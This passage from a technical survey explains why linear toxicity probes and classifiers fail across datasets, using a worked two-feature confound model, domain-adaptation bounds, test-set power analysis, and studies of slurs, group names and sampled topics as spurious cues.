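On average, a toxic text with the confounding property scores 1 + 3.2 = 4.2, and one without it scores 1 − 3.2 = −2.2. Non-toxic texts average 2.2 with the property and −4.2 without it. A non-toxic text from a heated dispute therefore usually scores higher than a toxic text from a calm one.

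Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give a formula for the AUROC of two normal clusters with the same spread: Φ(gap / (√2·σ)). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the difference between the average scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a cluster. For this probe σ = √(1² + 1.6²) ≈ 1.89. Each class contains two clusters, so there are several kinds of toxic–harmless pair:

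| Texts in the pair with s = y | Share of pairs | Gap | Chance that the toxic text scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | q² | 8.4 | 0.999 |
| One | 2q(1−q) | 2.0 | 0.773 |
| Neither | (1−q)² | −4.4 | 0.050 |

The AUROC is the average of the last column, weighted by the shares. The next table gives results for the source and two targets that differ from it only in q, along with results for a probe that uses only x₁. Accuracy is computed at a threshold of zero.

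| Dataset | Source probe, AUROC | Source probe, accuracy | x₁ alone, AUROC | x₁ alone, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, q = 0.9 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 | 84% |
| Target, q = 0.5 | 0.65 | 55% | 0.92 | 84% |
| Target, q = 0.1 | 0.19 | 21% | 0.92 | 84% |

The toxicity feature was present and equally readable in all three datasets, but the source probe still failed on two of them. A probe trained on the target dataset with q = 0.5 would have the direction (1, 0) and an AUROC of 0.92. One trained on the target dataset with q = 0.1 would reach 0.95, but only by giving the confound a weight opposite in sign to the source probe's.

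### AUROC below chance

An AUROC well below 0.5 means the scores still carry information about the labels, but with the wrong sign. At q = 0.1, both texts break the source pattern in 81% of pairs, and in those pairs the toxic text scores higher only 5% of the time. The AUROC falls below 0.5 once q drops below about 0.35. At q = 0.5, it is still above 0.5 because x₁ still helps.

Reversing the probe's sign would raise its AUROC at q = 0.1 from 0.19 to 0.81. But nobody would know to do this without target labels, and the reversed probe would have an AUROC of 0.05 on the source dataset.

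Testing on held-out source texts doesn't reveal the problem, because they have the same q as the training texts. Anyone choosing between the two probes by held-out AUROC would even pick the wrong one, because it scores 0.95 and the other scores 0.92. Collecting more source texts would only make the 0.95 estimate more precise. The source probe's errors are concentrated in the small group of texts where s ≠ y. It classifies only 12% of these correctly, compared with 99% of the texts where s = y. Someone who had recorded s could discover this by scoring the two groups of held-out texts separately, but people don't usually record a confound they haven't thought of.

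*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model with the same strengths, 1 and 2, to approximate Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds mostly appear in front of water. A classifier that only handles texts (or birds) that follow the pattern can use both features and have an error rate of 1.3%. If a single classifier must also handle the exceptions, its error rate on the worse of the two groups is at least 15.9%. The probe that uses only x₁ has exactly this error rate on both groups. Ignoring the confound is therefore the safest choice when q is unknown, but it raises the error rate on texts that follow the pattern by 14.6 percentage points.

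This kind of analysis predates its use on language-model probes. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, used simulations and experiments on two image datasets to study why very large models can do worse on minority groups while improving on average. They identified two properties of the training data as the cause: the proportions of majority and minority examples (q in the two-feature model) and the signal-to-noise ratio of the misleading feature (b).

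### A correct direction with the wrong threshold

In the same model, a misplaced threshold can reduce accuracy to near chance without changing the AUROC. Suppose the probe uses x₁ alone, and x₁ is 3 lower for every text in the target. Toxic texts now average −2 and non-toxic ones −4. The gap and the noise are unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But at its old threshold of zero, the probe flags only about 2% of toxic texts, compared with 84% in the source. Its accuracy on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts is 51%.

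A threshold of −3 restores the original 84% accuracy, but the confounded probe reaches only about 60% in the target with q = 0.5, even with the best threshold.

Resetting the threshold takes either a few labels or a good estimate of the share of texts that are toxic. The average target score, which can be computed without labels, works as the threshold if half of the texts are toxic, since the average is then −3. If only 10% are toxic, the average is −3.8, and a threshold there catches 96% of toxic texts but also flags 42% of harmless ones.

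### Why a probe uses a confound that it doesn't need

In the two-feature model, x₁ alone misclassifies 16% of texts, so using the confound improves accuracy on the source. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use a confound even when the toxicity feature alone is enough to classify every text correctly and the confound adds no accuracy.

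Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if the classes are perfectly separable and training continues long enough. Kumar and colleagues make three main assumptions, chosen to give the probe every advantage except the last:

- The concept and the other features occupy separate coordinates of the activation.
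- The concept's own features separate the two classes perfectly.
- Among the examples closest to the boundary of the ideal probe, the other features also separate the classes.

Under these conditions, the max-margin probe always gives some weight to the other features. Suppose, for example, that mildly toxic texts have the activation (1, 1) and severely toxic ones (3, −1), while borderline harmless texts have (−1, −1) and clearly harmless ones (−3, 1). The first number separates the classes perfectly. A probe with direction (1, 0) leaves a distance of 1 between the boundary and the nearest texts. Tilting the direction to (1, 1) increases this distance to 1.41 without misclassifying anything, so the max-margin probe has the tilted direction. This is true even if 90% of the texts are severely toxic or clearly harmless, in which case the second number moves the probe's score toward the wrong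 class for most of the dataset. If a target dataset contained mildly toxic texts at (1, −2), this probe would misclassify them as harmless, although the first number alone classifies them correctly.

Toxicity datasets rarely meet the second assumption, since raters disagree and no probe reaches 100% accuracy. This worsens the problem, because an imperfect probe can also gain accuracy by using the confound. Kumar and colleagues note that earlier work on probing had already made this argument. Their own result shows that a probe can rely on the confound even when the concept is well encoded.

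A probe's reliance on a confound also affects experiments that remove the probe's direction from the activations. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that ignored a concept, then repeatedly fitted a probe for the concept and projected out its direction. The concepts were negation words in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that may contradict each other, and the author's gender or race in two sets of tweets. Whenever the concept was correlated with the main label, the MultiNLI classifier was reduced to guessing and the tweet classifiers dropped below 60% accuracy, although removing a concept that a classifier ignores should leave its accuracy unchanged. Accuracy fell because the probes' directions included features that the main task needed.

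The two-feature model has the same problem. Removing the direction (1, 1.6) from a two-number activation leaves only the perpendicular direction, (1.6, −1). On the target with q = 0.5, the remaining direction detects toxicity with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.65 for the removed one, so an ablation meant to delete toxicity would leave the better detector in place. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues subtracted their probe's direction from GPT-2, some of the effect could have come from other features that contributed to that direction.

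How much a feature varies matters as well as its position. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) explains this through the penalty on large weights that people normally add to logistic regression. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to change the score, so using it adds little to the penalty. In the two-feature model, x₁ has a variance of 2 and x₂ has a variance of 5. For a one-standard-deviation change in the feature to move the score by 1, the squared weight must be 1/2 for x₁ but only 1/5 for x₂. If a confound such as topic or format produces larger differences in the activations than toxicity does, this penalty biases the probe toward the confound.

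Whitening removes the preference by transforming the activations so that every direction has the same variance. For the difference-in-means probe above, it reduces the weight on the confound from 1.6 to 0.66. The AUROC becomes 0.97 in the source, 0.78 at q = 0.5 and 0.46 at q = 0.1, so the probe improves in all three cases but still depends on the confound. In experiments on real data, Holstege and colleagues found that whitening raised accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, the only text dataset of their three. They suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature in MultiNLI, and that the classifier may need them anyway.

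### A general bound on the target error

The two-feature model gives exact answers because everything about the target is known. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what one can guarantee about a target with few or no labels. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their main bound is

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how differently the two datasets are distributed, as far as linear probes can detect. Any two linear probes disagree with each other at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target. Half of d is the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs of probes. Measuring d requires no toxicity labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to calculate a closely related divergence from the error of a classifier trained to tell source texts from target texts. The last term,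 λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single linear probe could achieve.

When q is 0.9 in the source and 0.1 in the target, the two probes whose disagreement rate changes most between the datasets are the one that reads only x₁ and the one that reads only x₂. They disagree on 24% of source texts and 76% of target texts, so ½d is 0.76 − 0.24 = 0.52. The best joint probe reads only x₁ and misclassifies 16% of texts in each dataset, so λ is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

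| Probe | Source error | ½d | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.6) | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| x₁ alone | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.32 | Just under 1.00 | 0.16 |

The bound holds for both probes, but it gives a weaker guarantee for the one that transfers perfectly. This is because ½d and λ depend only on the datasets and the kind of probe, so they are the same in both rows. Only the source error differs, and the confounded probe has the lower one. The bound can show when transfer should be safe, namely when the datasets look alike and one probe could work well on both, but it doesn't help to choose between two source probes.

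λ is the harder term to deal with in practice because measuring it requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues allow the two datasets to have different labelling rules but expect the difference to be small. Their example is spam filtering, where users generally agree about what counts as spam. That assumption is much riskier for toxicity. In the earlier example of raters who disagree on 120 of 1,000 sentences, λ is at least 0.12 even though the texts are identical. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that when λ is large, no classifier does well on both datasets, so training on the source alone can't produce a good one for the target.

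λ can also be large because of noise, even when both datasets define toxicity the same way. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes λ as a measure of how far the two labelling rules diverge, which is zero if the rules are identical and one of the available classifiers can express them. But it argues that the bounds are practical only when each input determines its label. In the two-feature model, toxicity affects x₁ the same way in both datasets, yet λ is 0.32, only because noise makes the classes overlap. The classes also overlap in the activations of real comments, and disagreement among raters adds more noise.

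### Low scores and small test sets

A poor AUROC on a target may also come from too little data. Hai and Li studied this for probes that detect demographic attributes (gender, race, religion and age), and their statistical argument applies to toxicity probes without change. If the scores on a test set have no relation to the labels, the measured AUROC averages 0.5, with variance

(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12·n₊·n₋)

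where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of texts in the two classes. From this one can calculate how good a probe has to be for a test to detect it reliably. The last column below assumes a one-sided test at the 5% level and asks for an 80% chance of detection.

| Toxic texts | Non-toxic texts | Standard deviation at chance | AUROC needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.097 | 0.74 |
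| 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.030 | 0.58 |

The size of the smaller class matters most, which is a problem when toxic texts are rare. On a test set with 10 toxic and 90 harmless texts, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.65 would look no better than chance about half the time. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered" instead of taking it as evidence that the model doesn't represent the attribute.

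They also found that common ways of repeating a test can make weak results look stronger. When they cross-validated with five random splits of the same data and treated the five results as independent, pure noise appeared significant at the nominal 5% level between 22% and 37% of the time.

A probe's AUROC can stay low even on a large test set if few of the texts contain the signal. Hai and Li tested six language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, on sentences that mentioned a demographic group, and their probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for every model and attribute. They then used sets of 300 sentences in which only 30% had such a mention and the others had random labels. The AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. No probe could be expected to do much better, because in 49% of the pairs that AUROC compares, neither sentence has a mention and the ranking is random. A probe that ranks all other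 pairs correctly has an expected AUROC of only 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755.

Implicit toxicity would have a similar effect. Suppose that only 30% of the toxic texts in a target dataset differ from harmless ones in the model's activations. A perfect probe would rank those correctly and the rest at chance, for an AUROC of 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65. The confounded probe has the same AUROC at q = 0.5, even though the toxicity feature is fully readable there. Training a probe on the target would distinguish the two cases, because its AUROC would stay at 0.65 with implicit toxicity but reach 0.92 with the confound.

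But a probe trained on the target dataset needs enough texts to learn from. In simulations with weak signals, Hai and Li found that trained probes needed a share of informative texts 2 to 2.5 times as large as an ideal probe would need to detect the signal. More flexible probes didn't help. On samples of about 300 sentences from real models, a small neural network typically scored 0.015 lower than the linear probe, and a kernel classifier 0.068 lower. So when a new probe trained on a few hundred target texts does badly, the cause may be too little data, missing information or noisy labels.

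### How real activations differ from the model

In the two-feature model, toxicity and the confound are on separate coordinates, but in a language model their directions may overlap. A probe then can't exclude the confound without losing part of the toxicity signal. Hai and Li give an upper limit on AUROC when a strong source of variation is unrelated to the label but has correlation ρ with the direction being probed. The limit is Φ(D·√(1−ρ²)/√2), where D is the distance between the classes in standard deviations. For x₁ alone, D is 2, so a correlation of 0.6 would lower the best possible AUROC from 0.92 to 0.87.

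Real activations also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a probe can memorize examples where the confound and the label disagree. Holstege and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 training examples, a confound that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and about 2,000 coordinates, all but two of them noise. The probe classified most examples by the confound and used the noise to fit the remaining 10%. It could therefore make no training errors, which left no misclassified examples that might have revealed the problem. A probe with 1,024 weights has plenty of room to memorize exceptions when trained on a few hundred texts, but little when trained on half a million comments.

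The model also simplifies the datasets. It has a single confound that is equally reliable for toxic and non-toxic texts, whereas slurs or topics may be common in one class and merely uncommon in the other. It also assumes that the toxicity signal *a* is the same in the source and target. If the target's toxicity is subtler, *a* will be smaller there, and even a probe with no confound will lose accuracy.

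Hai and Li induced a confound in real activations. They resampled their training sentences so that gender correlated with whether a sentence was about a profession or a personality trait, then tested the probe on balanced data. The AUROC was 0.699 with no correlation and 0.615 with a correlation of 0.8 (q = 0.9). This drop is smaller than in the two-feature model, but there was less room for a drop because only 30% of the sentences mentioned gender. The results for intermediate correlations came from one random draw each and were erratic, with a correlation of 0.2 giving a slightly better result than none. The experiment therefore supports an overall loss in performance, but not a precise relation between the strength of a confound and the size of the loss.

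## Slurs, named groups and topics as stand-ins for toxicity

In many toxicity datasets, texts labeled toxic are more likely to contain slurs and swear words, the names of frequently attacked groups, or vocabulary from the topics the dataset's creators happened to sample. A classifier that relies on such a cue misses toxic texts without it and flags harmless texts that contain it. Researchers measured most of these errors between 2018 and 2022, in classifiers trained on words alone or in whole language models retrained on the labels. A probe leaves the language model unchanged, so the error rates they found don't directly apply to probes. But people train probes on the same datasets, which contain the same correlations.

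### Slurs and swear words

Abuse is explicit if it contains slurs, insults or swear words, and implicit if it conveys hostility in other ways, such as through sarcasm or stereotypes. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of claiming that most members of some group are poor because they don't value education. *Implicitly abusive language*, a position paper, divides implicit abuse into several subtypes. A probe that has learned one subtype may not detect the others.

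Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, estimated how much of the abuse in six datasets is explicit by counting the abusive posts with at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words. They also trained and tested the same simple word-based classifier, FastText, within each dataset:

| Dataset | Source | Abusive posts with an abusive word | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
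| Jigsaw toxicity | Wikipedia | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Mixed | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Mixed | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar | Facebook | 32.7% | 70.4 |

The classifier does worse when the abuse is less explicit, except on Waseem, where the high score has another cause (discussed below under topics). Looking up words in the lexicon alone would find 77% of the abuse in the Wikipedia comments, but almost none in ToxiGen, where about 98% of texts contain no profanity or slurs.

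These shares are rough, because the lexicon lacks some abusive words and contains some harmless ones. Wiegand and colleagues call the shares lower bounds because of the missing words. The lexicon's smaller version lists 551 words as abusive, including "aloof" and "gossip". In *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Razo and Kübler (2020) had three native speakers check those words and kept only 151. Word lists also go out of date when people switch to code words. Yin and Zubiaga mention "Skype", "Google" and "banana" as ordinary words that have taken on hateful meanings.

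Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, measured both kinds of error. They retrained the language model BERT to recognize toxic Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets. It caught 94% of the tweets that raters had labelled abusive, 62% of the hateful ones, 35% of the racist ones and 26% of the sexist ones, and it correctly labelled 96% of the normal ones as non-toxic. They also sorted all the texts into 20 topics with a topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. In one topic, which consisted almost entirely of profanity, the classifier caught at least 99% of the tweets in each of the four abusive classes, including the sexist tweets that it mostly missed in other topics.

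The classifier did much worse on harmless tweets in the profanity topic, labelling only 26% of them as normal. Only about 54 of the 53,851 normal tweets (0.1%) fell into this topic. The classifier wrongly flagged about 40 of them, out of roughly 2,150 false alarms in total. The raters had labelled about 3,650 other tweets in the topic as abusive or hateful. When so few tweets with friendly swearing are labelled normal, errors on them barely affect the overall score, and a probe could get nearly all of them wrong without anyone noticing.

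### Anti-Asian abuse during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic brought new topics and new forms of abuse that were absent from older classifiers' training data. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, used this to test explicit and implicit abuse separately. They retrained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on older datasets and tested it on two sets of pandemic tweets, COVID-HATE and East-Asian Prejudice. They counted a tweet as explicit if a reader could recognize the abuse without knowing about the pandemic. By their own hand count, 85% of the hateful tweets in COVID-HATE were explicit, compared with 8% in a sample from East-Asian Prejudice.

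| Training data | AUROC on East-Asian Prejudice (mostly implicit) | AUROC on COVID-HATE (mostly explicit) |
|---|---|---|
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| COVID-HATE | 0.86 | – |
| Founta tweets | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia, profane toxic comments only | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The first row is the equivalent of a target-trained probe. It shows that RoBERTa can learn to separate the mostly implicit tweets, although here the training also changed the language model. The classifier in the last row was trained on only 1,294 toxic comments, all from the profanity topic. It did almost as well on COVID-HATE as the classifier trained on the full set of 43,737 comments, which suggests that mostly the detection of explicit abuse transferred.

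The Wikipedia classifier's performance differs less between the two test sets than the paper's F1 scores suggest (0.69 on COVID-HATE and 0.27 on East-Asian Prejudice), because F1 depends on the share of hateful tweets, which is 43% in the first set and 19% in the second. The AUROC gap is only 0.10, and both AUROCs are far below the 0.96 that the classifier reached on Wikipedia. The labelling rules account for some of this loss. A rude tweet counts as negative in the pandemic datasets unless it expresses hate, so a classifier that flags rudeness produces false positives there.

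The new vocabulary also mattered. COVID-HATE has only 2,319 tweets, and its abuse is mostly explicit, yet training on it gave an AUROC of 0.86 on East-Asian Prejudice, where the abuse is mostly implicit. The two datasets share 50 of the 100 most frequent words in their hateful tweets, and about a third of those 50 concern the pandemic. The Wikipedia comments share just 15 such words with East-Asian Prejudice, all ordinary ones like "people" and "want".

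To find out what the classifiers had learned, Nejadgholi and colleagues adapted a method from computer vision called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), whose standard example is whether an image classifier associates stripes with zebras. It works as follows:

1. Pick a concept, such as explicit anti-Asian abuse, and collect 100 example tweets.
2. Run them through the retrained RoBERTa and record the activation from which the classifier computes its verdict.
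3. Average the activations of five randomly chosen examples to get a concept vector v. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Take 2,000 random tweets. For each one, with activation r, compute ∇h(r) · v, where h is the classifier's score for "abusive". A positive result means that moving the activation slightly along v raises the score.
5. For each concept vector, record the share of the 2,000 tweets with a positive result. The average of this share over the 1,000 vectors is the classifier's sensitivity to the concept.

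The fourth step is simpler for a linear probe. The probe's score is w · r + b, so its gradient with respect to r is w for every text. Adding a given concept vector to r therefore raises either all the scores or none of them.

The original TCAV finds the concept vector by training a linear classifier to separate examples of the concept from random texts. Nejadgholi and colleagues tried this but abandoned it because the results varied too much with the choice of random texts to be reproducible. A probe trained on a hundred examples might be just as sensitive to the choice of non-toxic texts.

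The Wikipedia classifier had a sensitivity of 0.96 to explicit anti-Asian abuse and 0.00 to implicit abuse from the East-Asian Prejudice dataset. The Founta classifier's sensitivities were 0.92 and 0.00. Only the classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice responded strongly to both, at 0.90 and 0.87. None of the classifiers associated neutral tweets about COVID-19 with abuse.

A classifier with a sensitivity of zero to a concept can still detect it to some extent. Random tweets also scored zero, because each concept vector is a plain average of activations, and the average tweet looks harmless. Implicit abuse could look slightly more toxic than a random tweet and still score zero. The Wikipedia classifier's AUROC of 0.64 on the mostly implicit tweets suggests that it detected some of the abuse.

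The researchers then adapted the method to measure the "degree of explicitness" of single texts. They averaged the activation of a new tweet with those of two explicitly abusive examples, repeated this with many random pairs, and computed the sensitivity as before. If the new tweet is explicit, the sensitivity stays close to 1. Otherwise, the tweet pulls the average away from explicit abuse and the sensitivity falls. This measure separated implicit from explicit tweets, which the classifier's confidence did not.

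The degree of explicitness also predicted the classifiers' mistakes. When it was low, they recognized harmless tweets but missed hateful ones, and when it was high, they caught hateful tweets but also flagged harmless ones.

Since the measure needs no labels for the new tweets, it can help researchers choose which ones to add to the training data. Adding the 3,000 least explicit tweets from East-Asian Prejudice to the Wikipedia comments raised the AUROC on East-Asian Prejudice from 0.64 to 0.81 and left it at 0.96 on the Wikipedia comments. Adding all 16,000 training tweets gave only 0.72 and 0.94, respectively. The 0.81 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the test results to choose how many tweets to add.

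### Names of groups

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied what happens when a dataset mentions some groups mainly in attacks on them. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports that 868 of the Wikipedia comments used in that study contain the word "gay", and that 57.4% of those are toxic.

About 10% of comments are toxic, so the odds that a comment is toxic are 1 to 9. For comments containing "gay", the odds are about 1.35 to 1, twelve times as high. A classifier that adds up the evidence from each word would start at −log 9, or about −2.2, because few comments are toxic. It would then add log 12, or about 2.5, for "gay", which is enough to push an otherwise neutral sentence over the threshold.

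Real classifiers did behave like this. Jigsaw slides published by the conference organizer Data Council list a toxicity score of 0.82 for a sentence announcing that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today, and 0.46 for a one-line definition of a Muslim. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco et al., 2019) reports that classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) points out that the people most affected by such errors include those who mention their own identity or describe abuse they have received.

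Dixon and colleagues measured the bias with a "pinned AUC". For each group name, they mixed texts containing the name with an equal number of texts from the whole test set and calculated the AUROC of the mixture. Suppose a classifier gives harmless texts a score of 0.1 and toxic texts 0.5, but 0.6 and 0.9 if they name a certain group. It ranks texts that name the group perfectly, and also texts that don't. But in a mixture with equal numbers of these four kinds of text, it ranks a quarter of the toxic–harmless pairs wrongly, because harmless texts that name the group score higher than toxic texts that don't. The AUROC is therefore 0.75, and no single threshold separates all the toxic texts from all the harmless ones.

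One weakness of pinned AUC is that it also depends on the share of toxic texts among those that name the group. In one worked example, the same score distributions produce a pinned AUC of 0.90, 0.94 or 0.97 as this share changes. Borkan and colleagues later split the measure into several AUROCs. One of these compares harmless texts that name the group with toxic texts that don't. In the example above it would be 0, which makes the problem obvious.

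To reduce the bias, Jigsaw added 4,620 presumably harmless texts from Wikipedia articles to 127,820 comments, according to the same slides. That is a small number for the size of the problem, since cutting the toxic share of comments with "gay" to 10% would take about 4,100 extra harmless texts for that word alone.

Group names also affect how well classifiers recognize hate aimed at other groups. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) combined four datasets, including Civil Comments and SBIC, and divided the hate speech by target. They trained a small version of BERT on hate against one group and tested it on hate against another. Its F1 score for hate often fell from over 70 to under 40. Hate made up 30% of each collection, and flagging every post would give an F1 of 46, so classifiers that scored below 40 were probably missing most of the hate.

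Transfer was better between groups of the same kind, such as two ethnic groups, and particularly poor from race or religion to gender and sexuality. The words most typical of each collection help explain this. Many are names of groups or slurs, but others come from specific stereotypes and disputes, such as "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. A classifier trained on one collection is unlikely to learn the words typical of another.

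In ToxiGen, Hartvigsen and colleagues removed part of this problem by balancing toxic and benign statements for each of 13 groups. A group's name alone therefore does not predict the label, and a probe has to use something else in the statement to do well. That could still be a stereotype word, such as "bomb", which would not help the probe detect hate against a group outside the 13.

Filtering ToxiGen by classifier score can weaken it as a test. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch, used 20,000 hateful statements that a RoBERTa classifier scored above 0.8 and 20,000 harmless ones that it scored below 0.2. This filtering yields cleaner labels, but it also excludes every harmless statement that the classifier misclassified as hateful, and those statements are the most likely to expose reliance on group names.

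### Topics introduced by sampling

Wiegand and colleagues attribute the surprisingly high score on the Waseem tweets to how the dataset's creators searched for them. Many of the tweets discuss women in sport, especially as football commentators. Wiegand's team ranked words by how much more often they occur in abusive tweets than their overall frequency would predict. In the Founta dataset, which is closer to a random sample of Twitter, swear words and insults filled the top ten. In the Waseem dataset, the top three were "commentator", "comedian" and "football".

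They then collected 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport" and ran the Waseem classifier on them. The classifier flagged 70% as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were.

Removing 25 topic words from the Waseem dataset, about 0.2% of its vocabulary, lowered the classifier's F1 on that dataset from 80.5 to 74.7. Wiegand and colleagues picked these words from the 100 most predictive ones, so the full effect of topic is probably larger. Authorship is another confound, because two accounts posted more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one posted 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could have learned these people's favourite subjects and style. Classifiers trained on the other five datasets reached an F1 of at most 64.8 on the Waseem tweets.

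A topic can also be a sign that a text is harmless. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found that 11 of their 20 topics were about running Wikipedia, with words like "page", "edit" and "copyright". These topics contain 58% of the normal comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. By these figures, about 3% of the comments in them are toxic, compared with 17% of the other comments. When the researchers trained a classifier only on comments from these topics, it flagged many normal tweets as toxic, apparently because they didn't resemble talk about editing.

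They also tried leaving these comments out of the full training set. The table shows the share of tweets classified correctly:

| Tweets | Full training set | Without normal comments on Wikipedia topics | Without any comments on Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Normal | 96% | 97% | 97% |

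Removing the normal comments on Wikipedia topics from the training data improved the results for all five classes without changing performance on Wikipedia itself. Moving the threshold could not have done this, since a lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more normal tweets. Changing the ratio of toxic to normal comments produced the same trade-off, and tripling the training data at a fixed ratio made no difference. The gains are small, though, and the classifier still missed most of the sexist and racist tweets, so topic explains only part of the failure.

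Wiegand and colleagues compared datasets that differ in both source and sampling. To separate the two effects, Razo and Kübler took comments from Wikipedia and from Civil Comments, and sampled each collection both at random and by topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". They concluded that the source of the texts can matter more than the sampling. Their results for abusive comments only partly support this. Sampling by topic words lowered the F1 from 65.6 to 52.0 on Wikipedia and from 33.7 to 28.9 on Civil Comments. The difference between the two sources is larger than either drop, but the drop of about 14 points on Wikipedia is not negligible.

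### Probes on a model's activations

More recent work looks for toxicity inside the language model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model represents toxicity more clearly when it is trained on more toxic text. They trained several copies of OLMo-1B, a small open language model, from scratch on the same amount of C4, a collection of filtered web pages. They varied how much text they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content, from 0% to 25% of the training text.

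In one experiment, a tiny model had to store 12 features in 4 dimensions, so some of their directions inevitably overlapped. A feature's "entanglement" was the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, which averaged around 0.8. As the rare features became more common, their entanglement fell towards that level. If the same happens to toxicity in a model trained on text filtered to remove it, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated features, making it harder for a probe to detect toxicity without also picking up those features.

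Li and colleagues tested this with linear probes on OLMo's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They recorded each head's activation at the last token of 8,960 ToxiGen texts, trained a probe for each head on four fifths of the texts to predict the human toxicity labels, and tested it on the rest. The probes were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on C4 alone (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate.

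The one-point gain is small, but the directions differed much more in their effect on the output. The researchers shifted the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity while the models continued ToxiGen prompts. The weakest shift lowered the average toxicity score, out of 100, from 41.4 to 36.3 in the model trained on C4 alone and from 49.5 to 16.3 in a model trained with 10% 4chan data. Both models lost about the same small amount of general language ability.

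Group names alone are unlikely to explain these probes' accuracy on ToxiGen. But Li and colleagues trained and tested them on the same dataset, so the results don't show whether a clearer representation of toxicity also helps a probe transfer.

To examine more closely what a probe's direction represents, they trained separate probes on the residual stream, this time with Jigsaw comments. For the most accurate layer in each model, they listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors lay closest to the probe's direction. (The model compares each token's output vector with its final activation to compute how likely that token is to come next.) By their count, about 6 of the 50 tokens were toxic for the model trained on C4 alone and 11 for the one trained with 4chan data. They take this as further evidence that the second model represents toxicity better.

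Both lists include names of groups. The first contains "gay", an outdated word for Black people, and a fragment that could be an ethnic slur or just the beginning of "Japanese". The second contains "Jew" and "Jews" next to "stupid" and "worst". Toxic Jigsaw comments often mention such groups, so the probes may well rely on their names.

The lists are only weak evidence of this, however. They show which words the direction would make more likely as the next token, whereas the probe's reliance on a word depends on how that word affects its score when it appears in the input. A hostile passage may make a group's name more likely to come next, so the name could appear on the list even if the probe detected only hostility. Most of the tokens on both lists, such as "WorldCat", "gnu" and "helm", also have no clear connection with toxicity. Any direction, even a random one, will have some tokens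 closest to it. If 50,000 tokens pointed in random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space, a cosine similarity of about 0.1 would be enough to reach the top 50. Li and colleagues report neither the similarities nor a list for a random direction.

The same lists for the ToxiGen probes would help explain why group names appear in the Jigsaw probes' lists. If the ToxiGen lists had no group names, the Jigsaw labels would be the likely cause. A more direct test is to change only the group named in a harmless sentence and see whether the probe's score changes.

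### Word cues that belong to toxicity

A probe can be right to respond to slurs. Most people would say that "You're an idiot" is toxic because of the word "idiot", and replacing it with "electrician" makes the sentence harmless. But replacing "football" with "tennis" in a sexist remark about a football commentator leaves it just as sexist, so the word "football" isn't what makes the remark toxic.

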